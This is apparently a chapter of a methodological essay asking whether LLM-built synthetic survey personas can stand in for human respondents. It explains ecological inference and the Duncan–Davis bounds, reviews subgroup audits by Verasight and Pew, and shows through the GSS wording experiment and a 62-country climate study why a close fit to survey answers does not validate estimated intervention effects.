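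Despite the inflation, the richer personas' effects correlated with the human effects at $r = 0.92$, though with only five experiments the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The high correlation is encouraging for finding which of several interventions has the largest effect, but it is little help in deciding whether an effect justifies its cost. For demographic personas the correlation was 0.05, because almost all of them gave the same answer within each condition of the power experiment, which produced an absurd effect size of 32.37. Their correlation rises to 0.87 on a bounded measure of effect size.

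The 2024 version reported an even higher correlation, 0.98, for interview personas based on GPT-4o. That figure depended heavily on a human effect of 9.45 in the experiment on perceived intent, far larger than the effects in the other four experiments. Park and colleagues have since corrected this effect to 0.41, and the correlation for the GPT-4o personas is now 0.68.

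## Whether matching the whole population shows that subgroups are right

Park and colleagues could compare each persona with the person it represented, but most developers can only compare their personas' totals with a survey's published totals. If the totals agree, developers must still infer that the personas accurately represent subgroups such as pensioners, rural voters and recent immigrants. Social scientists call this step from totals to groups or individuals *ecological inference*, and the classic examples of its failure come from their own field.

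### Robinson's correlations

Sociologists who lacked data on individuals often correlated percentages across areas instead, and then drew conclusions about individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), W. S. Robinson checked this practice against the 1930 US census, which had figures for both areas and individuals.

Robinson's first example was race and illiteracy. Among people aged ten and over, 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate, and the correlation between race and illiteracy across individuals was 0.203. When he correlated the percentages for the 48 states, he got 0.773. With the census's nine geographic divisions, he got 0.946, more than four times the individual figure.

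The area correlations had the right sign for race but the wrong sign for country of birth. The census counted 1.3 million illiterates among 13.2 million foreign-born people (9.9%) and 2.6 million among 84.1 million natives (3.1%), so the individual correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118. Across states it was −0.526, and across the nine divisions −0.619. Anyone with only the area percentages would have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives. The usual explanation is that immigrants settled mainly in northern and western states where most natives could read, while illiteracy was highest in the South, where few immigrants lived.

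Robinson also derived the relation between the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it is

$$r = \eta_X\eta_Y\, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w .$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across individuals, $r_e$ the correlation across areas, and $r_w$ the average correlation among people who live in the same area. Each $\eta$ measures how strongly a characteristic clusters by area, from 0 if every area has the same share to 1 if everyone in an area is alike. Most variation in literacy was within states, so the $\eta$ values were small and $r$ depended mainly on $r_w$, but area percentages contain no information about $r_w$.

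Selvin, not Robinson, introduced the name "ecological fallacy" in 1958, and the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had already made Robinson's point in 1939, according to an article by Hubert and Wainer quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011).

Evaluations of synthetic personas sometimes rest on area figures too. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) cites work by Yu and colleagues in which a language model's state results for the 2020 presidential election correlated above 0.9 with the real ones. Robinson's formula doesn't apply directly to that correlation, which compares simulated with real votes, but the same gap exists because a state's total is compatible with many different splits between its young and old voters. A high correlation shows that the model can identify which states lean Democratic, which it could do without being able to predict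 how any particular person votes.

### What a total implies about a group

Suppose group A is 80% of a country's population and group B is the other 20%, and a developer asks both people and personas whether they support a policy.

| | Share of population | Support among people | Support among personas | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 60% | 52.5% | −7.5 points |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
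| Everyone | 100% | 54% | 54% | 0 |

The totals match exactly, yet the personas are wrong about group B by 30 points and put the groups in the wrong order. A minister who relied on them would expect the minority to welcome a policy that most of it rejects. Group A is four times as large as B, so the error in B has to be four times the error in A for the two to cancel. The smaller a group is, the larger the error in it that a modest error elsewhere can offset.

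Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out in 1953 how much a total does imply. If a share $T$ of everyone supports the policy and a group makes up a share $w$ of the population, then support within the group, $p$, must satisfy

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T-(1-w)}{w}\right) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{T}{w}\right).$$

The lower limit assumes that everyone outside the group supports the policy and the group supplies only the remaining supporters. The upper limit assumes that all the supporters belong to the group. For group A, the majority, the limits are $(54-20)/80 = 42.5\%$ and $54/80 = 67.5\%$. For group B, the minority, they are 0% and 100%, so the total does not narrow the range of possible support in that group at all.

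If the total is 54%, support in any group that makes up less than 46% of the population could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A total close to unanimity is more informative. If 95% of people support a policy, support in a group that makes up a fifth of the population is at least 75%. But in a group that makes up a twentieth, support could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

In Robinson's census tables, New England in 1930 had 76,000 Black residents aged ten and over, 6,626,000 white residents, and 244,000 people who could not read. These totals alone limit the illiteracy rate among white residents to between 2.5% and 3.7%, but they allow any rate from 0% to 100% among Black residents. The true rates were 3.6% for white residents and about 5% for Black residents.

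These calculations assume that the two totals agree exactly, which they never do in practice. A poll of 1,000 people with a result of 54% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the personas were wrong by 30 points about a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and right about everyone else, their total would be off by 3 points, which would concern few developers.

A defender of the method could answer that errors might cancel on one question, but would hardly do so on 150. This would be a good argument if the errors in different groups were independent. However, a common kind of error cancels on every question. Suppose a model has a good idea of the national figure and of which groups lie above and below it, but misjudges the distances, and multiplies each of them by the same factor $c$:

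$$\hat{p}_g = T + c\,(p_g - T).$$

Weighted by group size, the groups' distances from the national figure average to zero, so the simulated total equals $T$ for any value of $c$. If $c$ is 2, the personas put support at 66% in group A and 6% in group B. If $c$ is 0.5, they put it at 57% and 42%. In both cases the total is 54%, the same as in the true population. A model that exaggerates group differences and one that flattens them can therefore both match a thousand national totals exactly.

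### Methods that add an assumption

The Duncan–Davis limits require only that the totals and group sizes are correct. Later methods give narrower answers, but they assume more and need totals from many areas with different mixes of the groups.

Leo Goodman proposed the simplest of these methods, also in 1953. Let $x_i$ be the share of area $i$'s population that belongs to group B, and $T_i$ the area's total. Then

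$$T_i = p_A(1-x_i) + p_B\,x_i .$$

If each group's support is the same everywhere, the area totals lie on a straight line when plotted against B's share of the population, and the ends of that line give the support in each group. Suppose a district where B is 10% of the population has a total of 57%, and a district where B is 30% has a total of 51%. Support falls by 6 points as B's share rises by 20, so the line correctly gives 60% support in a district with no B residents and 30% in a district with only B residents. The method still works if support varies somewhat between areas, provided that the variation is unrelated to the areas' composition.

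Robinson's figures on immigrants violate that condition. Natives were more literate in states with more immigrants, so the line relating illiteracy to the immigrant share slopes down, and Goodman's method would wrongly imply that the foreign-born were less often illiterate than natives.

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), Gary King combined the two approaches. His method applies the Duncan–Davis limits in every area, which rules out impossible answers such as support of −10%. It then assumes that each group's support varies across areas around a common value, following a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. The basic version also assumes that this variation is unrelated to the areas' composition and that the areas are independent of each other. King's method uses more of the information in the totals than Goodman's, but no one can tell from the totals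 alone whether its assumptions hold. In a 1998 review, David Freedman and colleagues argued that its diagnostic checks could not reliably distinguish good estimates from bad ones.

A developer without survey data on a group could use one of these methods to estimate its opinions, then compare the personas with the estimate. The comparison would be only as reliable as the assumption behind the estimate. If group B's members in mixed neighbourhoods think differently from those in neighbourhoods of their own, the developer may reject accurate personas or approve inaccurate ones.

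### Who the personas are and how they answer

A synthetic population can go wrong because it contains the wrong people, or because the right people give the wrong answers. With $w_g$ for a group's share of the population, $p_g$ for its support, and hats for the simulated values, the error in the total splits into two parts:

$$\sum_g \hat{w}_g\hat{p}_g - \sum_g w_g p_g = \underbrace{\sum_g(\hat{w}_g - w_g)\,\hat{p}_g}_{\text{composition}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\hat{p}_g - p_g)}_{\text{answers}} .$$

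When a sample has too few young people, pollsters routinely give each young respondent more weight. The same correction works for personas when the mix of groups is wrong. Suppose group B makes up 40% of the personas instead of 20%, but each group answers correctly. The simulated total is then 48%. Counting each B persona half as much, and each A persona a third more, restores the true figure of 54%.

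Reweighting changes how much each group counts but not how its personas answer. In the table above, the personas already have the right composition, so reweighting doesn't reduce the 30-point error. It can also make a total less accurate. If 66% of A personas and 36% of B personas support the policy, and B makes up 40% of the personas, the total is 54%, which is correct. Correcting the composition raises it to 60%, because the surplus of B personas had offset the excess support in both groups.

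Composition is harder to correct when a language model writes the personas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started from demographic profiles and had models add increasing detail, up to free-text descriptions of a person's life. They used the personas to forecast US presidential elections and to answer opinion surveys. The more of a persona the model had written, the further the forecasts moved towards the Democrats, and with the fullest descriptions the Democratic candidate was forecast to win every state.

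These personas could have matched the census on age, sex and race and still produced a wrong forecast. The added detail seems to have turned a typical 60-year-old man from Oklahoma into an unusually liberal one. Weighting by demographics cannot correct this, because the error is within each demographic group. A developer could also weight by party, if the personas state one and a reliable national figure exists. But a life story implies many other traits, such as trust in doctors or contentment, and for most of them nobody publishes the population's true distribution.

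The silicon sampling of Argyle and colleagues avoids this problem by taking its backstories from real survey respondents. If each persona copies a real respondent's characteristics and the developer weights both samples the same way, any difference between the samples must come from the answers. Some of the audits below use this design.

### What audits have found in subgroups

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, made one of the first careful comparisons of synthetic and human survey answers. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt the characteristics of respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, then asked how the personas felt about various social and political groups. The average answers came close to the human ones. But the personas' answers varied far less, and the relations between people's characteristics and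 their feelings often differed from those in the human survey. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results three months later. OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since then, so the exact figures are only of historical interest. But newer models have also repeatedly produced accurate averages while getting the differences between kinds of people wrong.

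The most detailed later figures come from Verasight, a US company that sells surveys of human respondents and so has an interest in showing that synthetic respondents are worse. But its reports give the prompts, samples and numbers, including results in which the personas did well.

In its first audit, Morris built a persona for each of 1,500 adults whom Verasight had surveyed in June 2025. Each persona specified age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. Morris tried several OpenAI models, whose average error on national totals ranged from 4 to 23 points. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had an average error of 4 points on national totals and 8 points in demographic subgroups. The table compares the share of each group that disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president.

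| Group | People | Personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 60% | +5 |
| Black adults | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Young adults | 68% | 76% | +8 |
| Adults of another race (not white, Black or Hispanic) | 60% | 40% | −20 |

Both samples had the same people and weights, so these errors are in the answers. Noise in the human survey must account for some of the increase from 4 to 8 points, since percentages for a subgroup are less precise than national ones. But noise is unlikely to account for the gap among Black adults. If they made up about 12% of the sample, the margin of error on their 70% would be roughly 7 points, less than half the difference.

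Trump's approval rating was also an easy question, because pollsters have published thousands of results on it. Morris added a question that the model could not have seen, about limiting local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. Among people, 28% were in favour, 43% were against and 29% didn't know. Among the personas, 59% were in favour, 41% were against and none was unsure, so the totals alone were enough to show that the personas were wrong. Large errors in the totals are common outside politics. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, put 52 questions to 2,000 adults and their personas, and the average error in the totals was 12.1 points on politics but 23.4 points on health care. A health service that wants to test its screening letter on personas may therefore find that even the national figures do not match.

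Verasight then tried to build the best synthetic poll it could. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) drew 1,000 profiles of adult citizens from US census data. They used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each profile's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each persona was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The researchers weighted the results to national figures, as they would for an ordinary poll.

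The personas' totals were within about 2 points of the human results on Trump's approval and on which party people wanted to vote for in the congressional elections, which is close to what a repeat poll of the same size would achieve. The average errors across all 16 questions were larger, and they were largest when the researchers divided the personas by party.

| Group | Average error in points |
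|---|---|
| All adults | 6.6 |
| Education groups | 7.6 to 9.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

This ordering is surprising because party groups in a normal poll are large and their answers are relatively precise. But the simulated Republicans were not conservative enough, and the simulated Democrats were not liberal enough. Because the parties are similar in size, much of these opposite errors canceled out in the total. Using 5,000 personas instead of 500 lowered the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, since more personas reduce sampling noise but not the model's mistakes.

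Morris and colleagues tried to divide the error between the personas' composition and their answers. The predicted attitudes missed the true national figures by about 3.6 points on average, and the researchers attributed the remaining 3.0 points to the language model. This division is rough at best. Average absolute errors can't simply be added, because a mistake in a persona's party can either cancel or worsen a mistake in its answer. The 3.6 points also measure error in party, ideology and the other predicted attitudes, not in the answers to the 16 questions.

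The way the researchers built the personas may explain part of the error in the party groups. They predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, each based on demographics and location. Unless the method links these predictions, it will produce too many conservative Democrats and too many Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris. Even if a language model answered perfectly for every persona, it would then place both parties too near the middle. Weighting the personas to the correct number of Democrats would not help, because it would not change the mix of views among those Democrats.

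In one variant, Morris and colleagues also asked the model to estimate the national result directly, then moved all the personas' answers halfway towards that estimate. This helped with difficult questions about recent events, but it makes the total weaker evidence about the personas, because the total now comes partly from an estimate that didn't involve them. And because the shift is the same for every persona, it can't correct a model that puts two groups in the wrong order.

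Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published its own test in September 2026. Pew sells no synthetic product, but it has a stake in human surveys and holds that speaking to the public is essential to measuring its opinion. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins gave a poor picture of public opinion as a whole and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

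Those two tendencies often go together. A model that always picks the likeliest answer for a description makes each group look unanimous, which also widens the gaps between groups. If 60% of one group and 30% of another support a policy, and the descriptions give only group membership, the model will report 100% and 0%, so a 30-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. Suchecki and Florès found that persona descriptions had an outsized influence, which fits this pattern.

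Verasight's next audit, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, found the opposite. The team simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races and adjusted the simulated electorates to match the 2024 election and current figures on party membership. They recorded their forecasts five weeks before the vote, so the model could not have learned the results. The forecasts of the winning margin had a typical error of 8.3 points (the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight), compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same date. The forecasts were right about the winner in 9 races, and the polls in 10.

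With only 14 races, those differences are too small to settle which method forecasts better. The subgroup results are more informative. Verasight compared the simulated voters with a large poll of actual voters and found that the divides between groups mostly ran in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but were too small. The errors were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A campaign would want to test its messages on these voters because they are the least committed.

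Pew found values of the factor $c$ above 1, while Verasight's two later audits found values below 1. The way the researchers obtained the answers may partly explain this difference. In the 2025 audit, where the simulation overstated Black adults' disapproval of Trump, the model had to name one answer per persona. In the later audits it gave probabilities, so an uncertain model could give answers closer to the middle. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot take a correction from one system and apply it to another. Shrinking all group differences by a third would have made some of these simulations more accurate and others less so, and a developer could not have told which from the national totals.

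### Checking fidelity within subgroups

An advocate of synthetic personas could reply that developers should measure fidelity in each subgroup. This solves the basic form of the problem. In the example of groups A and B, a survey of group B would reveal the 30-point error. Developers could then use the personas only for groups where they had proved accurate, or use the human answers to correct the others.

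The main obstacle is the number of people in the survey. The table shows the margin of error for a question that splits opinion evenly, in a simple random sample of 3,000 people, about the size the General Social Survey aims for.

| Group's share of the population | Respondents | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 600 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 150 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 30 | 17.9 |

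The real margins are wider, because the GSS samples households in clusters and asks many questions of only some respondents. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, a survey of this size can reveal a 30-point error but cannot show that the error is below 5 points. Showing that would require a margin well under 5 points, and even a 5-point margin requires about 384 members of the group. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, an ordinary random sample would need about 38,400 respondents to include that many members.

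When Pew Research Center (2023) compared six online samples, it aimed for 5,000 adults in each to limit sampling error for small demographic groups, and it interviewed 29,937 people in total. Researchers can also recruit extra members of a small group, which is cheaper than enlarging the whole survey. Either way, the people a developer most needs evidence about are the most expensive to survey, and avoiding that expense is a large part of the appeal of synthetic personas.

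Even a subgroup of 50 people supplies 7,500 answers if each person answers 150 questions. That is enough to estimate fairly well how often personas match people in that group across the whole survey, and Park and colleagues' data allow such comparisons. But a decision usually depends on one or two questions, and the developer still has only 50 answers to each. Morris would not have learned from good average accuracy among Black adults that the personas overstated that group's disapproval of Trump by 15 points.

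Groups also overlap, and errors can cancel inside a subgroup as they do in the whole population. Suppose an invented country has two regions and two age groups, and each of the four combinations holds a quarter of the population. The table shows the level of support for a new bus line.

| | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| North, under 50 | 60% | 40% |
| North, 50 and over | 40% | 60% |
| South, under 50 | 40% | 60% |
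| South, 50 and over | 60% | 40% |

Support is 50% in the north, in the south, among the young and among the old, for both people and personas. A developer who checked the total, both regions and both age groups would find no error, even though the personas are off by 20 points in every combination of region and age. Finding the error requires breaking the results down by region and age together.

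The number of combinations grows quickly. Four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and three party positions make 288 combinations, so a survey of 3,000 would have about ten people in each on average, and many would have none. With so many comparisons, some personas will also appear badly wrong by chance, and a developer who drops those and keeps the rest has mostly selected personas that happened to match the survey.

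Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 language models with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a very large US survey of political opinion. The models were substantially less accurate for less common groups such as Black Republicans. If Black adults make up 12% of the population and a tenth of them are Republicans, a survey of 3,000 people would include 36 Black Republicans. Their answers would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on an evenly divided question, and would barely affect the results for Black adults or for Republicans as a whole.

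Multilevel models are a partial remedy. They estimate a small group's answers by combining its own few responses with those of similar groups. To estimate the views of Black Republicans in Georgia, for example, a statistician can also use responses from Black adults elsewhere, other Republicans, and other Georgians. This gives much more stable estimates from the same survey, but it assumes that the group resembles the others in ways the model can describe. That assumption is reasonable for many groups. It is least reliable for people whose views differ from what their race, party or region would suggest, and the language models were also least accurate for these people.

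## Whether matching survey answers shows that intervention effects are right

Even if a developer surveys enough people in every subgroup and the personas match all of them, the survey records only what people answer without the message or policy. The effect of an intervention also depends on how people respond with the message or policy, which the survey doesn't measure.

### Untreated answers leave the effect open

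Suppose that 40% of people would book a screening without the health service's reminder letter. Two developers each build a synthetic population in which 40% would book. The two populations also give identical answers to every question in the GSS, so they get the same score on any metric of agreement with the survey. Both developers then add the letter to the prompts.

| | Without the letter | With the letter | Simulated effect |
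|---|---|---|---|
| Personas that trust the letter | 40% | 44% | +4 points |
| Personas that distrust the letter | 40% | 36% | −4 points |

The populations could differ only in one line of the prompt, which tells each persona to become less willing to book if it reads a letter from the health service. No GSS question contains such a letter, so the line need not change any GSS answer.

Let $e_0$ be the error in the simulated average without the letter and $e_1$ the error with it. Then

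$$\hat{\tau}-\tau = e_1 - e_0 .$$

A survey provides information only about $e_0$. If the match is perfect, $e_0$ is zero and the effect error equals $e_1$, which the survey doesn't constrain. If 40% book without the letter, its effect could be anywhere from −40 to +60 points, and a perfect survey match rules out none of these values. Matching every individual doesn't help either, because it shows who would book without the letter, not who would change their mind after receiving it.

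Advocates reply that the model produces treated and untreated answers by the same process, so success with one should carry over to the other. This hypothesis is reasonable but needs its own evidence, because the two populations in the table have the same survey score and at most one of them can correctly predict the letter's effect.

Personas can start from the same survey answers as people and still respond much less to an intervention. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reconstructed a study in which 4,003 Americans estimated how many of their compatriots support climate action. Some then read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Shao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build a persona for each respondent and put the respondent's own earlier estimate in the prompt, so the personas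 started from exactly the same estimates as the people. The message raised people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but the personas' by only 0.065, about a fifth as much. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this result after seeing the data, so it needs a fresh test, although the gap is much larger than its margin of error.

### Matching both arms is not enough

A developer with access to a human experiment can also compare the personas' answers with people's answers, both in the group that received the letter and in the group that did not. This is a much better check, but the estimated effect of the letter can be far off even when the answers match closely in both groups.

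| | Without the letter | With the letter | Average error in each arm | Effect | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 44% | | +4 | |
| Simulator with a constant bias | 50% | 54% | 10 points | +4 | 0 |
| Simulator with a close fit | 37% | 47% | 3 points | +10 | +6 points |

One simulator has a constant bias, which cancels out of the estimated effect. The other is too low without the letter and too high with it, so its two errors add up and it more than doubles the effect. Choosing between them by fit to the survey answers would select the second simulator.

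If the simulated average in each arm is within $\varepsilon$ points of the human average, the error in the estimated effect is at most $2\varepsilon$. To guarantee an effect estimate within 2 points, a developer needs both averages to be within 1 point. Verasight's best synthetic poll came within about 2 points on its two most successful questions. Errors of that size in each arm could produce an effect error of up to 4 points, as large as the letter's effect.

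The limit is useless when the developer measures fit person by person. Individual errors on a scale from 0 to 100 often average more than 20 points, so the limit would allow an effect error of more than 40 points.

What matters is whether the errors in the two arms move together. Suppose a developer tests many messages, and the errors in each arm have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the effect error is then

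$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} .$$

This is 2 points when $\sigma = 10$ and $\rho = 0.98$, but 4.2 points when $\sigma = 3$ and $\rho = 0$. Survey fidelity depends on $\sigma$, and we can't estimate $\rho$ from a survey without an intervention.

### The experiment inside the General Social Survey

The GSS asks respondents whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". NORC assigns the wording at random, and the rest of the question is the same. This comparison belongs to a set of randomised experiments within the GSS that began in 1984.

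Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, compared answers from about 29,300 respondents across 15 rounds of the survey. On average, the share who said "too little" was 43.7 points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare", and the gap ranged from 38.3 to 46.8 points. The gap remained in 2018, when 23.6% said "too little" about welfare and 73.2% about assistance to the poor, according to Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*.

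The wording can be treated as an intervention with a known effect of 49.6 points. The table compares the 2018 figures with two invented sets of personas.

| Share who say "too little" | "Welfare" | "Assistance to the poor" | Average of the two | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2018 | 23.6% | 73.2% | 48.4% | +49.6 |
| Personas that ignore the wording | 48.4% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 0 |
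| Personas that react the wrong way | 73.2% | 23.6% | 48.4% | −49.6 |

A developer who merged the two wordings into one item about help for the poor would find a perfect match in every row. Scoring the wordings separately would reveal the error, but an overall score could easily hide it. The personas that ignore the wording are wrong by 24.8 points on each of the two questions, which adds only a third of a point to the average error in a test of 150 questions.

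Pooling has hidden a real error of this kind, though on a small scale. Shao and colleagues also simulated group discussions with and without an AI facilitator and used GPT-4o to count the facts mentioned. A research assistant then recounted the facts that participants had mentioned in some of the groups. In five groups simulated with a Mistral model, the assistant counted 0.67 fewer facts per group than GPT-4o when there was no facilitator and 0.50 more when there was one. Across all five groups, the average counts differed by only 0.20 facts, but the estimated effect of the facilitator was off by 1.17.

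The spending questions could give developers an easy first test of effects. Smith found effects of very different sizes across the eleven pairs of wordings. Support is 26.3 points higher for "solving the problems of the big cities" than for "assistance to big cities", and 10.2 points higher for "halting the rising crime rate" than for "law enforcement". For space exploration and defence, the wording makes almost no difference. Developers who already compare personas with the GSS could check whether the personas reproduce this pattern.

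Reproducing the welfare experiment's result would still be weak evidence that personas can predict the effect of a new message. Researchers have published on the experiment for decades, so the results may be in a language model's training data. Changing the label also changes what the question is about, whereas a campaign tries to change people's minds about the same question.

A correct average effect would not show that the subgroup effects are correct either. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) analysed the rounds from 1986 to 2010 and found that the wording had a clear effect even in subpopulations as small as 20% of the sample. However, *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) reports that Green and Kern found a larger effect among Republicans than among Democrats. Personas that gave both parties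 the same effect could reproduce the national figure and still mislead a campaign about whom its wording would influence.

### A direct test in 62 countries

These examples show that simulated answers can match survey data and still give the wrong intervention effects, but not how often this happens. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) had already questioned whether resemblance to human data can support causal conclusions. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested this on a large scale by measuring how closely simulated answers matched human data and how accurately the same answers estimated treatment effects.

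Li and Ji used an experiment in which researchers had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a control group. For example, some participants read that 99% of climate scientists agree about climate change, and others wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and they could do a tedious online task to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

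They then built a persona for each participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The persona descriptions included age, gender, country, education, household possessions, political orientation and the person's estimate of the scientific consensus. If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt also included its text.

Li and Ji measured fit mainly by the average gap between each persona's answer and the real person's answer. They calculated the effect error, the gap between the simulated and the human effect, for each intervention in each country. They compared the language models with two kinds of conventional regression, ordinary least squares and LASSO (which shrinks the influence of weak predictors).

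| Error in points | Least squares | LASSO | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers, all outcomes | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Effects, all outcomes | 4.4 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Effects on belief | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effects on policy support | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Effects on tree planting | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

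The language models' errors on individual answers were on average 1.07 times those of the regressions, but their effect errors were 2.10 times as large. The errors on individual answers alone would have given little reason to prefer one method to another. GPT-4o-mini had the best fit of the three language models but the largest overall effect error.

The errors are also large compared with the effects. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, who ran the human experiment, found that the best interventions raised belief and policy support by only two or three points, and that none increased tree planting.

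Fit was no better a guide to where the simulations got the effects right. Across countries, models and prompts, the rank correlation between individual error and effect error was 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the countries in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For individual combinations of model and outcome, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.22. With GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were in both the top ten for fit and the top ten for accuracy of effects. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 62 countries would typically share one or two.

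### Choosing a prompt by its fit

Developers usually try several prompts and keep the one whose answers look most human. Li and Ji imitated this by testing five improved prompts on 5,093 people from the control group. As in ordinary commercial work, nobody could calculate an effect at this stage.

The prompt with the best fit included the real answers of six similar people. It lowered the average individual error in this sample from 23.8 to 22.9 points. Li and Ji also kept a prompt based on a theory that traces environmental action back to people's values. With this prompt, the model had to infer a persona's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. Its individual error was 23.8 points, almost the same as without any improvement and the third lowest of the five.

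In the full experiment, adding real answers improved the fit of all three models but increased the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Gemini's effect error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. The prompt about values reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations and lowered the overall effect error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Across both prompts, larger improvements in fit tended to go with larger increases in effect error, though the rank correlation of −0.52 is imprecise, with an interval from −0.79 to −0.07.

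The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in individual error, but together with its interaction with the type of outcome, it accounted for between 21% and 65% of the variation in effect error, depending on the model. A developer who compared prompts by individual error would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

Part of the trade-off may come from how Li and Ji measured fit. Suppose that 45% of the control group plant all eight trees and the rest plant none, and that a message raises the share to 55%, an effect of 10 points. A model that predicts a score of 45 for everyone in the control group and 55 for everyone who read the message gets the effect exactly right, with an average individual error of 49.5 points. Predicting 0 for everyone in the control group and 100 for everyone else lowers the error to 45 points, but the simulated effect is then 100 points.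 Predicting the most common answer gives the lowest error here, so a small shift in behavior that changes the most common answer can produce a much larger simulated effect.

This could explain why tree planting produced the most extreme results. Even the regressions had individual errors of about 40 points on that outcome, which suggests that many people scored near one end of the scale or the other. A different measure of fit might have led to a better choice of prompt. But the simulated answers would have been the same, and a developer who looks only at the control group can't tell which measure to trust.

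With GPT-4o-mini, the two prompts improved the fit of individual answers most in richer countries and those with wide internet access, but the improvements in predicted intervention effects showed no such pattern. Making personas equally realistic in every country therefore would not ensure that they predicted effects equally accurately.

### What the models did with the messages

Li and Ji also edited three of the messages to see what GPT-4o-mini was responding to. One version only paraphrased the text, another removed its persuasive content, and a third reversed the argument. For example, the original message about scientific consensus attributed climate change mainly to human activity, while the reversed version attributed it to natural cycles.

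For attitudes, the model responded to the argument. Reversing the consensus message reduced the overestimate of its effect by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 points for policy support. For tree planting, the changes made little sense. Paraphrasing the same message lowered the effect error by 0.4 points, removing its persuasive content raised the error by 3.5 points, and reversing its argument lowered the error by 1.3 points.

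These edits can show whether a simulation responds coherently, but not whether it is accurate. No human participants read the edited messages, so Li and Ji had to compare all versions with the originals' effects on people. The reversed consensus message still included the statement that nearly all experts agree the Earth is warming, which could strengthen belief in climate change.

Belief and action were also too closely related in the simulations. Among people, belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at only 0.11, an example of the well-known gap between attitudes and behaviour. Among GPT-4o-mini's personas the correlation was 0.39, rising to 0.49 with the prompt that supplied real answers and 0.75 with the prompt about values, even though the model answered the questions on belief and planting in separate runs. The interventions' effects on belief were unrelated to their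 effects on planting among people (−0.03), but the two correlated at 0.82 among personas given the prompt about values.

Li and Ji suggest that the models partly infer how people will act from what they believe, which would explain why a persuasive message seems to produce action too readily. But the prompt about values had both the tightest link between belief and action and the most accurate effects overall, so the tight link can't be the main source of the errors in the effects.

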